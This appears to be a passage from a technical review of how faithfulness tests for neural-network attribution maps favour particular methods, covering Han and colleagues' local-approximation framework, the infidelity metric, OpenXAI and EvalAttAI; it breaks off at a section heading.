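For a linear model, a test that zeroes features favours gradient-times-input, while one that adds zero-mean noise favours the absolute gradient. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that such matches between tests and methods are general. They show that eight common methods, including the plain gradient, each find the linear model that best approximates the network on a set of perturbed inputs. The methods differ in which perturbations they use and how they measure the approximation error. A test should therefore favour methods that use perturbations similar to its own.

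### Explanations as local imitations

Han and colleagues call their framework *local function approximation*. Let $\xi$ be a random perturbation of the input $x$. The explanation is the simple model $g^*$ that imitates the network $f$ with the smallest average loss:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \big[ \ell(f, g, x, \xi) \big]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models allowed, which are linear for all eight methods, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of perturbations, or *neighbourhood*, and $\ell$ is a loss that measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The weights of $g^*$ form the attribution map.

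There are two losses. Squared error compares the outputs of the two models, and *gradient matching* compares their slopes. With Gaussian noise added to the input, gradient matching looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi} \big\| \nabla f(x + \xi) - w \big\|^2$$

The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so the solution is $w = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\xi)]$, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, the noisy copies approach $x$ and the average approaches the plain gradient, provided the gradient is continuous at $x$.

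The other methods come from different choices of neighbourhood and loss:

| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | $x$ plus Gaussian noise, with the noise shrinking to zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | $x$ times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
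| Gradient-times-input | $x$ times a random number between $a$ and 1, with $a$ approaching 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | $x$ with random features at zero, favouring copies close to $x$ | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | $x$ with random features at zero, under the Shapley weighting | Squared error |
| Occlusion | $x$ with one feature at zero | Squared error on the fall in output |

It may seem circular to derive gradients from a loss that compares gradients. But under Gaussian noise, squared error leads to the same answer. C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features that fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021), the regression weight for feature $i$ works out, given enough samples, as

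$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(a_i, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\right]$$

where $a$ is the noisy input and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The equality is Stein's lemma, a standard result about the normal distribution. The left side uses only the model's outputs, and the right side is SmoothGrad. So whoever wants the linear model that best predicts a network's outputs under Gaussian noise will end up with averaged gradients, even without computing a single derivative.

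For the methods in the last five rows of the table, the linear model takes the multiplier $\xi$ as its input instead of the perturbed image $x\xi$. Its weight for a feature then covers the whole change from absent to present, so it includes the feature's value as a factor. Strictly, this breaks Han and colleagues' condition for a valid loss, which is that the loss is zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree on the perturbed inputs. They point out that feeding $x\xi$ to the linear model instead would turn gradient-times-input into the plain gradient and remove the final multiplication from Integrated Gradients.

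Some methods, including Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT, don't fit the framework. The absolute gradient doesn't fit either, because a map without negative values can't reproduce a linear model with negative weights. Yet it is the version of the gradient that gives the best ranking under noise.

### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a *no free lunch theorem* for explanations. It uses a measure of how far the network is from being linear. Take the linear model whose worst loss anywhere in the input domain $\mathcal{X}$ is smallest, and call that worst loss $d$:

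$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \; \ell(f, g, x')$$

where $\ell(f, g, x')$ is the loss at the input $x'$. The theorem runs as follows. Suppose an explanation $g^*$ has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ everywhere in its own neighbourhood of $x$. Then $x$ has another neighbourhood in which the loss of $g^*$ reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

The proof takes $x_{\text{adv}}$ to be the point in the whole input domain where $g^*$ has its largest loss, and the second neighbourhood to be the straight line from $x$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$. The largest loss on that line is therefore the loss at $x_{\text{adv}}$. Since $g^*$ is one of the linear models in $\mathcal{G}$, this loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the smallest worst-case loss of any model in $\mathcal{G}$.

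We can explain $f(x) = x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 3 by its tangent at $x = 1$, the line $2x - 1$. The tangent is exact at 1 and least accurate at 3, where it gives 5 instead of 9, a squared error of 16. The best line for the whole interval is $3x - 1.125$, which is never off by more than 1.125, so $d = 1.125^2 \approx 1.27$. By the theorem, there is a neighbourhood where the tangent's squared error reaches at least 1.27, and the interval from 1 to 3 is one.

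The theorem is much weaker than its name suggests. It is a worst-case result about a single point, so the average loss in the second neighbourhood could still be tiny. The proof picks that neighbourhood to make one particular explanation do badly, and the neighbourhood needn't resemble the perturbations in any real test. The theorem also doesn't show that a different explanation would do better there. The proof never uses the assumption that $g^*$ does well in its own neighbourhood, so it doesn't establish a trade-off between accuracy in one neighbourhood and accuracy in another.

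The theorem is also trivial when the model is linear, as Han and colleagues note. Then $d(f, \mathcal{G}) = 0$, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at least zero. But the plain gradient and gradient-times-input score best on different tests even when the model is linear, so that disagreement must have another cause.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a different and in some ways stronger limit. They call an explanation informative if, for someone who already knows the model's prediction at $x$, it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that $f$ could be. They measure complexity by how well functions in the set can fit random labels. If $f$ could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative, because functions that share a value and a gradient at $x$ can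 behave in almost any way elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if we also know that the model's slopes and curvature are small.

### Zeros against noise on real data

Han and colleagues tested the match between methods and perturbations on two tabular datasets. One, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 records with 20 features, such as a country's health spending, for predicting life expectancy. The other, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 9,871 applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant would avoid falling 90 days behind on payments. On each dataset they trained one linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units each.

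For each of 100 test points, they took the $k$ lowest-ranked features in a map and either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. They recorded the absolute change in the prediction, averaging over 100 draws of the noise. Changing unimportant features should barely affect the output, so a smaller change means a better map. They also ran the test on the $k$ highest-ranked features, where a larger change is better.

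On the life-expectancy network with three hidden layers, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input did best when it set features to zero. Han and colleagues report the same pattern for both datasets and all models, whether the test perturbed the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked features. They conclude that a test's type of perturbation directly determines how well each method performs.

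The experiment is good evidence that the choice between zeros and noise can reverse a ranking. It is weaker evidence for the theorem it was meant to illustrate, because the same split appears for linear regression, where the theorem guarantees nothing. A simpler explanation, the same one as for linear models, is that the five methods that won under zeroing all multiply by the feature's value in some form, while the two that won under noise don't.

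The networks may also have been nearly linear. On the life-expectancy data, the three-layer network's test squared error was only 16% lower than linear regression's. On the credit data, all three networks reached 75% accuracy and logistic regression reached 74%. These results suggest that nonlinearity helped little on these tasks, though similar performance doesn't prove that the networks learned similar functions to the linear models.

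*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) provides some related evidence for image networks and extends the same idea to more sampling distributions. Using 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18 network, Tan and colleagues fitted linear explanations with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, then measured how well each explanation predicted the network's outputs within a given distance of the photograph. The distance at which an explanation was most accurate depended on the noise used to fit it.

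They also found that the distance between LIME's samples and the original photograph is about 0.7 times the length of the image vector. We should expect this if LIME blacks out each segment with probability one half, because the squared distance is then about half the squared length, and $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. LIME's samples are therefore far outside the neighbourhood that a gradient describes, even though LIME is usually described as a local method.

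### The best map under the infidelity metric

The link between a test and its best method is clearest for *infidelity*, a metric that Yeh and colleagues introduced. It treats an attribution map $\phi$ as a prediction of how the output will change. Subtract a random perturbation $I$ from the input. The map predicts that the output will fall by $I^\top \phi$, the sum of each feature's score times its change, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

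$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - \Delta_I\big)^2\Big], \qquad \Delta_I = f(x) - f(x - I)$$

Lower is better. Unlike the deletion score, infidelity depends on the size and sign of every score in the map.

This is a linear regression with the perturbations as inputs and the falls in output as the values to predict. Setting the derivative with respect to $\phi$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\,\phi = \mathbb{E}[I \Delta_I]$, so if the matrix has an inverse, the best possible map is

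$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1} \, \mathbb{E}[I \Delta_I]$$

Yeh and colleagues rewrite $\Delta_I$ as $I^\top$ times the average gradient along the straight line from $x - I$ to $x$. The best map is therefore a weighted average of gradients taken at points between the original input and the perturbed ones. If the perturbations are tiny, all those points are close to $x$.

To get the plain gradient, pick one feature at random and change it by a small amount $\epsilon$, so that $I = \epsilon e_i$, where $e_i$ is 1 for feature $i$ and 0 for the rest. With $d$ features, each equally likely, $\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]$ is $\epsilon^2/d$ times the identity matrix, and entry $i$ of $\mathbb{E}[I\Delta_I]$ is $\epsilon/d$ times the fall in output. Dividing one by the other gives

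$$\phi^*_i = \frac{f(x) - f(x - \epsilon e_i)}{\epsilon} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0$$

Other perturbations favor other methods. If the test sets one feature at a time to zero, multiplying the best map by the input gives occlusion. If it zeroes random subsets under the Shapley weighting, the same multiplication gives the Shapley value. For independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, $\phi^*$ is the regression weight that Agarwal and colleagues derived, so the best method is SmoothGrad with the same noise level as the test. For a general non-linear model, the plain gradient is exactly optimal only in the limit as the noise approaches zero.

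For the function $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, the best score depends on the size of the change. Lowering $x$ by $\epsilon$ reduces the output by $2\epsilon - \epsilon^2$, so the best score is $2 - \epsilon$. This approaches 2, the gradient, as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and equals 1 when $\epsilon = 1$, which sets $x$ to zero. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the gradient has an infidelity of 0.0001, while a score of 1 has an infidelity of 0.0081. The two tie at $\epsilon = 0.5$, and for larger changes the score of 1 has the lower infidelity.

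In general, the gradient's advantage depends on the model's curvature. If $L$ is the most the slope can change per unit of distance within reach of the perturbations, Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient's infidelity is at most

$$\frac{L^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\,\|I\|^4$$

The bound is zero for a linear model and otherwise grows with the fourth power of the perturbation's size. This fits the result of Günther and colleagues, which also requires limits on slopes and curvature for a gradient to be informative.

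The region where a linear explanation is accurate can be extremely small. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) gives an example with two classes of data on concentric spheres. In this example, a linear explanation must either make large errors or cover a share of the data that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

Infidelity doesn't favour gradients when the perturbations are large. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues replaced the whole image with random noise centred on black. The plain gradient's infidelity was 4.12, against 2.75 for Integrated Gradients (without the final multiplication by the input), 1.84 for SmoothGrad and 0.51 for the map that minimises infidelity under this perturbation. They rescaled each map to its best overall size before scoring it, so the gradient's worse score wasn't just due to the scale of its values. When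 they switched to the Shapley perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity, as the theory predicts.

A small study with people suggests that matching the perturbation to the question can help. Yeh and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures with a photograph in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the photograph and the other on the caption, and 16 participants had to use the maps to work out which. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 88% with the map that minimises infidelity when the test removes one half at a time. Guessing would give 50%. The third map had an advantage, though, because its perturbations split the picture into the same two halves that participants had to choose between.

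### Tests with more than one moving part

*DeepFaith* (2025) proves that a single attribution map can be optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once, including infidelity, deletion and insertion. The proof takes the effect of each perturbation as given. For the metrics that use only a ranking, it also assumes that the effect of keeping features is negatively correlated with the effect of perturbing them. Different metric formulas can therefore share a best explanation under these conditions, but the result doesn't show that they share one in general.

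Different perturbation tests can favor different explanations of the same output. The saturating model from earlier, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) + 0.1\,x_3$, outputs 1.1 at $(1, 1, 1)$, and the single feature that best explains this output depends on the test. Removing feature 3 lowers the output by 0.1, while removing feature 1 has no effect because feature 2 compensates, so feature 3 scores higher on a metric that removes the chosen feature. Feature 1 scores much higher if the metric instead keeps only the chosen feature and zeros the rest, because feature 1 alone gives an output of 1.0 and feature 3 alone gives 0.1.

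The removal version of this test is called *comprehensiveness*, and the keeping version is called *sufficiency*. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It breaks eight faithfulness metrics into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons into one score. Han and colleagues' framework deals mostly with the first choice.

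Researchers can also start from a method and build a test that it wins. Researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed that credit denial notices give as reasons the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a correlation metric that ranks notices of a given length exactly as this procedure does, so the notices it selects always score highest. They did this to expose the assumptions behind the procedure, not to endorse it.

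### The case for gradients on continuous data

Han and colleagues prefer some neighbourhoods to others, and propose a sanity check called *model recovery*: if the network is a linear model, the explanation should return that model. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the weights $w_i$, while the other five methods return $w_i x_i$ and fail. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous data, or versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input without the multiplication by the input. For binary data they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, because a gradient describes the model's behaviour at values between 0 and 1, which binary features never take.

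The five methods fail partly because they return $w_i x_i$ instead of the weight $w_i$. Anyone who knows the input can recover the weight by dividing by $x_i$, unless $x_i$ is zero. The check also assumes that the weights are the right answer for a linear model, which someone interested in each feature's contribution would dispute.

Their other argument is that zeroing can miss a feature's effect, because a test that either keeps a feature or sets it to zero uses only two of its values. Suppose $f(x) = \sin(wx)$ and $wx$ is a whole multiple of $\pi$. The output is then 0 both at the original input and after zeroing, so occlusion gives the feature a score of zero, although the slope at $x$ is $w$ or $-w$ and the output varies between −1 and 1 on the way. The frequencies $w$ and $w + 2\pi/x$ also give identical outputs at both values, so zeroing cannot distinguish them. Han and colleagues conclude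 that on-off perturbations are inadequate for models with strong high-frequency components.

High frequencies can also make the plain gradient misleading. The function $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$ is a straight line with a slope of 1 plus a ripple too small to matter for most purposes. At $x = 2\pi$ its gradient is 11, but setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by exactly $2\pi$, as if the slope were 1. SmoothGrad with a noise standard deviation of just 0.01 averages out the ripple and gives 1.

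## Which benchmarks have ranked plain gradients near the top?

Two benchmarks, OpenXAI for tabular data and EvalAttAI for small images, have ranked the plain gradient at or near the top across several datasets and models. SmoothGrad ranked first among 16 kinds of map in a related test built on adversarial attacks. All three tests change inputs slightly instead of removing features, and a gradient should predict the output best when changes are small. In OpenXAI, the gradient also benefited from the settings of the rival methods and the choice of ground truth. In EvalAttAI, the sign and scale of the maps may have decided the result.

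### OpenXAI and its prediction gaps

In *OpenXAI*, Chirag Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on one synthetic and seven real tabular datasets covering credit, criminal records, income and health. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units.

Two of their metrics are perturbation tests. *Prediction Gap on Important feature perturbation*, or PGI, adds noise to the $k$ highest-ranked features of an input and leaves the rest alone:

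$$\mathrm{PGI}(x, k) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the predicted probability and $x'$ is a noisy copy of $x$. A higher value is better. The companion metric, PGU, adds noise to all the other features, so a lower value is better. Agarwal and colleagues computed both metrics for every $k$ and took the area under each curve.

The test draws noise 100 times per input from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. All features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a typical change is about a tenth of a feature's range. A binary feature can't change by a tenth, so the test flips it with a probability of about 0.08, which gives binary and continuous features the same average size of change.

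The table gives the PGI scores on the neural networks. The last row is the plain average of the eight scores above it.

| Dataset | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Gradient-times-input | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| German Credit | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.030 |
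| HELOC | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Adult Income | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| COMPAS | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Pima Diabetes | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Framingham Heart | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
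| Average | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.042 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are the most faithful methods on PGI. The three are effectively tied, as their scores differ by at most 0.001 on every dataset. Gradient-times-input and SHAP trail them by much more, and on Adult Income they do no better than a random ranking.

### Why the gradient does well on PGI

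Equal, independent noise with a mean of zero moves a linear model's output most when it is added to the features with the largest $|w_i|$. Ranking features by $|w_i|$ is also the best possible ranking for logistic regression with continuous features. The sigmoid function always increases, so a wider spread in $w^\top x$ means a larger average change in the probability. The gradient of the probability $p$ with respect to feature $i$ is $p(1-p)\,w_i$, and $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradient's magnitude gives the same ranking. This ranking also gives the lowest possible PGU, and none of these results rely on a Taylor approximation.

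The scores for the logistic regression on HELOC are consistent with the argument. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME all scored 0.076, compared with 0.046 for gradient-times-input, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for a random ranking. On Adult Income, LIME scored slightly higher than the plain gradient (0.126 against 0.124), but that dataset has discrete features, which the argument doesn't cover.

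The neural networks may not have been far from this ideal case. On six of the seven real datasets, the network's accuracy was at most 1.6 percentage points above logistic regression's, and on three of those six it was lower, so there is no sign that these networks needed much curvature. The exception was Pima Diabetes, where the network reached 78% and logistic regression 69%.

The settings of the other methods matter as much as the noise. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, LIME did best when the test replaced features with zeros, not when it added noise. Here it ties for first place under noise because OpenXAI doesn't run LIME in its on-off form. OpenXAI's version adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and fits a linear model to the results, which makes it close to C-LIME. SmoothGrad also uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so both methods sample from the same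 distribution as the test used to score them, at least for continuous features.

OpenXAI also runs Integrated Gradients without multiplying by the input, so for logistic regression it ranks features in the same order as the plain gradient. With the multiplication and an all-zeros reference, it would rank them in the same order as gradient-times-input. On HELOC, this change would have moved the Integrated Gradients score from 0.076 to 0.046.

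German Credit is the one dataset where gradient-times-input and SHAP come out ahead. Its 20 features expand to 60 columns because each category of a discrete feature gets its own yes-or-no column. The test perturbs such a column by flipping it, which moves it across its whole range instead of by a small step. The slope at the original input plausibly predicts less about a change that large, but one dataset isn't enough to establish that this explains the result.

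### An answer key that the gradient copies

OpenXAI's six other faithfulness metrics compare a map with a "ground truth" explanation. They measure, for example, what share of the top $k$ features the two have in common, whether those features have the same signs, and how many pairs of features are in the same order in both. On real data, these metrics apply only to logistic regression, where the ground truth is the model's coefficients.

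So the ground truth is the weight vector, and the plain gradient equals it up to a positive factor that doesn't affect any of the six metrics. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients accordingly got perfect or almost perfect scores on every dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, gradient-times-input did worse than chance, sharing 12.4% of its top features with the ground truth, compared with 19.7% for a random ranking.

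For logistic regression, the six ground-truth metrics and two prediction-gap metrics all reward ranking features by the size of their weights, so their agreement adds little independent support for the gradient.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that using the same answer key for every data point encourages identical explanations, when an explanation of an individual prediction should depend on the data point. They also point out that these metrics use little of the information in a model's weights. With two features, the weights (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.01) all produce the same scores for any given explanation, although the first model almost ignores its second feature and the second model treats the two nearly equally.

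*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tested the first objection on an OpenXAI classifier trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Rawal and colleagues looked for pairs of people who differed in at most two features but received different predictions. For one pair, who differed in age and length of stay, SHAP and the paper's own method assigned those features different importances for the two people, while LIME and the gradient methods assigned the same importances for both. Rawal and colleagues conclude that OpenXAI's winners "cannot explain individual predictions", and they declined to report OpenXAI's official scores for their method.

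The objection is sound for logistic regression, except that the gradient of the probability does change from person to person, because $p(1-p)$ changes. The features' relative importance stays the same. That is a defect if the goal is to explain what each feature contributed to one person's score, but not if the goal is to measure sensitivity, because the correct sensitivity ranking for a linear model is the same for everyone. The objection is weaker for neural networks, because their gradients can change direction from one input to another. The neural network scores also don't use the answer key.

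### Does PGI have a favourite built in?

Rawal and colleagues (2025) also argue that PGI favors particular methods. They reason, much as Han and colleagues do, that if a metric treats an explanation as a linear model of the network, the method that fits that model on the metric's own perturbations will score best. They claim that PGI is such a metric, with absolute error in place of squared error. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the claim and adds that a suitable choice of perturbation makes PGI emulate SHAP or LIME exactly.

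This argument describes infidelity, the metric of Yeh and colleagues, better than it describes PGI. PGI uses the map only to choose which features get noise, and then measures how far the output moves. Two maps with the same top features get the same PGI even if one of them, used as a linear model, predicts the output badly. The conclusion about gradients still holds, but only because noise on the features with the steepest slopes moves the output most.

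PGI and the gradient can also both miss a feature that the model depends on. Rawal and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when feature $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and never uses $x_2$. At the point $(2, 2)$, an explanation that names $x_1$ is clearly better than one that names $x_2$. But with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the input would have to move 20 standard deviations to cross the threshold, so PGI is zero for both explanations. The plain gradient is also zero for both features. Wider noise gives the two explanations different PGI scores, but it also tests the model on points that are less like the data.

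Their other evidence comes from models designed to mislead LIME or SHAP. On real data, each model predicts using only a protected attribute such as race or gender, but it behaves differently on synthetic inputs, which leads LIME or SHAP to attribute its predictions to a harmless feature. A good metric should score the true explanation above the false ones. PGI failed to do so for 3 of 10 models and PGU for 7 of 10, while the paper's own metric, AXE, never failed. AXE checks, without perturbing any inputs, whether the real data points most similar to $x$ on the explanation's top-ranked features get the same prediction as $x$.

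Rawal and colleagues take these failures as a sign that PGI and PGU are closely aligned with LIME and SHAP. PGI's results don't fit this explanation well. Its noise resembles LIME's, so we would expect it to fail mostly on the models designed to fool LIME, but it failed on one of those five and on two of the five designed to fool SHAP. A simpler reading is that any test that queries a model on synthetic inputs is vulnerable to a model that behaves differently on them.

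They also report that random explanations ranked "particularly well" on PGI and PGU in their OpenXAI runs on four datasets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenXAI's published scores, where the random ranking has the lowest PGI on seven of the eight neural networks.

### EvalAttAI and the direction of a map

In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) wanted a replacement for the deletion and insertion tests because the methods that did best on deletion tended to do worst on insertion. They had run both tests on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using three networks: a ResNet18 trained normally, a ResNet18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network that carries an estimate of uncertainty through its layers. They replaced pixels with the average colour in steps of 5%, up to 45% of the image, and recorded the accuracy. They attributed the conflicting results to the replaced pixels,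 which look unlike anything in the training data.

Their new test removes nothing. It multiplies the attribution map $a$ by 0.1, adds it to the image, and repeats:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a$$

Pixels with high scores change most, so a faithful map should make accuracy fall quickly. The metric is the area under the accuracy curve, relative to the curve for random noise, and lower is better. The table shows where the plain gradient ranked among six methods on CIFAR-10. The other five were SmoothGrad, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during backpropagation.

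| Test | Standard ResNet18 | Noise-trained ResNet18 | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5th | 6th | 2nd |
| Insertion | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| EvalAttAI | 2nd | 1st | 1st |

Only Grad-CAM beat a random order on the insertion test, so the insertion ranks are less impressive than they look. On EvalAttAI, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad ranked in the top two on every network. They were also the only methods that consistently beat random noise when Nielsen and colleagues added three sets of medical images.

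Whether this is a test of explanations or something else depends on what $a$ is the gradient of. Suppose it is the gradient of the training loss $L$, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For a small step $\epsilon$,

$$L(x + \epsilon a) - L(x) \approx \epsilon \, a^\top \nabla L$$

Among all maps of a given length, the one that points along $\nabla L$ raises the loss most when added to the image. Adding it is a basic adversarial attack. A metric that scored maps by this increase in loss would rank the gradient first almost by construction, and the result would show only that the attack works.

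Now suppose that $a$ is the gradient of the class score $S_c$, as in the usual definition of a saliency map. Then

$$S_c(x + \epsilon a) - S_c(x) \approx \epsilon \, \|\nabla S_c\|^2$$

which can't be negative. Adding the map makes the network give the class a *higher* score, and a perfectly accurate gradient should do badly.

The three-feature linear model from earlier, $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$ at $x = (0.2, 2, 1)$, shows the difference. Suppose the model predicts a class whenever its output is positive. The original output is 0.6, and the table gives the output after adding 0.1 times each map to $x$.

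| Map | Values | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss (rescaled) | (−3, −1, 2) | −0.8 |
| Gradient of the class score | (3, 1, −2) | 2.0 |
| Absolute gradient | (3, 1, 2) | 1.2 |
| Gradient-times-input | (0.6, 2, −2) | 1.38 |

Only the gradient of the loss changes the prediction. It contains the same information as the gradient of the class score, with the signs reversed, yet the two are at opposite ends of the ranking.

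The paper is ambiguous about which one it used. It defines gradient maps as derivatives of the class score or probability, but it also describes gradient-based methods as "derived directly from the loss function" and states that the perturbation is meant to lower the class score. The steep falls in accuracy suggest a loss gradient or a reversed sign, but they don't prove it, because a large enough step in almost any direction will reduce a network's accuracy.

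This ambiguity is more worrying because Nielsen and colleagues wrote their own code for two of the six methods, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and those were the same two that consistently beat random noise. They took the other four from Captum, a software library that normally differentiates a model's output, not its loss. If their own code differentiated the loss, much of the ranking could come from a difference in sign between the two pieces of software. This is a guess that only their code could confirm.

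Scale is a similar problem. Deletion uses only the order of the pixels, but EvalAttAI adds the map itself to the image, so doubling every score doubles the perturbation. The paper describes no step that puts the maps on a common scale. The random baseline has a standard deviation of 0.25 per value. Integrated Gradients scores for a probability can't add up to more than 1, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the average score is at most about 0.0003, though individual scores can be larger because positive and negative ones cancel. Without rescaling, a map could rank below random noise just because its scores are small.

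Nielsen and colleagues say they expected this result. They argue that the plain gradient should be the most faithful method because it works directly on the unmodified trained network. They recommend it as the primary attribution method and suggest that researchers work on making networks more robust instead of inventing better-looking maps. But occlusion and Integrated Gradients also use the trained network as it is, so this property doesn't set the gradient apart. The argument supports trusting the gradient as a correct derivative, which nobody disputes, but it gives no reason to think that the derivative answers the user's question.

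They also conclude that Bayesian networks are more explainable than the others when paired with the plain gradient, because accuracy fell fastest for that pairing relative to random noise. If the map is a loss gradient, the same result means those networks were the easiest to attack this way.

### Ranking pixels by undoing an attack

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, use an adversarial attack openly. Like Nielsen and colleagues, they object that blacked-out pixels take a network outside its training data, where its output fluctuates and it may mistake the blank area for another object. Their metric instead hides the important regions with changes too small to alter the look of the image much. It relies on the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, which shifts every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction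 raises the loss:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$$

The test starts from the attacked image and removes the perturbation from the highest-ranked pixels first, recording the class probability as it goes. If the map is good, the probability should recover quickly.

This setup is very close to the ideal case for a gradient. Every pixel has moved by the same distance, so to a first approximation it is best to restore pixels in order of absolute loss gradient. In the three-feature model, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers the output from 0.6 to 0. Restoring the features in order of absolute gradient (1, 3, 2) raises the output to 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.6. Ordering by the absolute value of gradient-times-input (2, 3, 1) raises it to 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.6.

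If a saliency map uses the gradient of a class's softmax probability, and the loss is the usual negative logarithm of that same probability, the map's gradient is proportional to the gradient of the loss, so their absolute values rank the pixels identically. A map based on the logit can rank them differently, because the loss also depends on the scores of the other classes.

Nieradzik and colleagues tested 16 kinds of map on 15 combinations of dataset and network, and SmoothGrad scored best. This fits the analysis, because SmoothGrad averages nearby gradients and so is still a gradient map. It may predict the effect of a step of size $\epsilon$ better than the slope at a single point does. The results didn't change when they replaced FGSM with PGD, a stronger attack that takes several small steps. But both attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so this check can't show whether the ranking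 would hold under a perturbation chosen without gradients.

Nieradzik and colleagues cite as an advantage of their metric that it ranks the methods more consistently across networks than deletion and insertion do. Nielsen and colleagues make a similar point about EvalAttAI. Consistent rankings are better than rankings that change at random, but we would also expect them from a biased metric. If equal small changes favour gradients on every network, the same family of methods will keep ranking highest, whether or not its maps are the most useful explanations.

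## Which tests rank plain gradients low?

The benchmarks that put the plain gradient near the top change their inputs only slightly. It does much worse in tests that replace pixels outright, retrain the model after removing pixels, or check whether a map highlights the right part of an image. One well-known check that randomises the model's weights instead of perturbing inputs does favour the gradient over several methods with better-looking maps, but later work has weakened that result.

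### Insertion and deletion on four ImageNet networks

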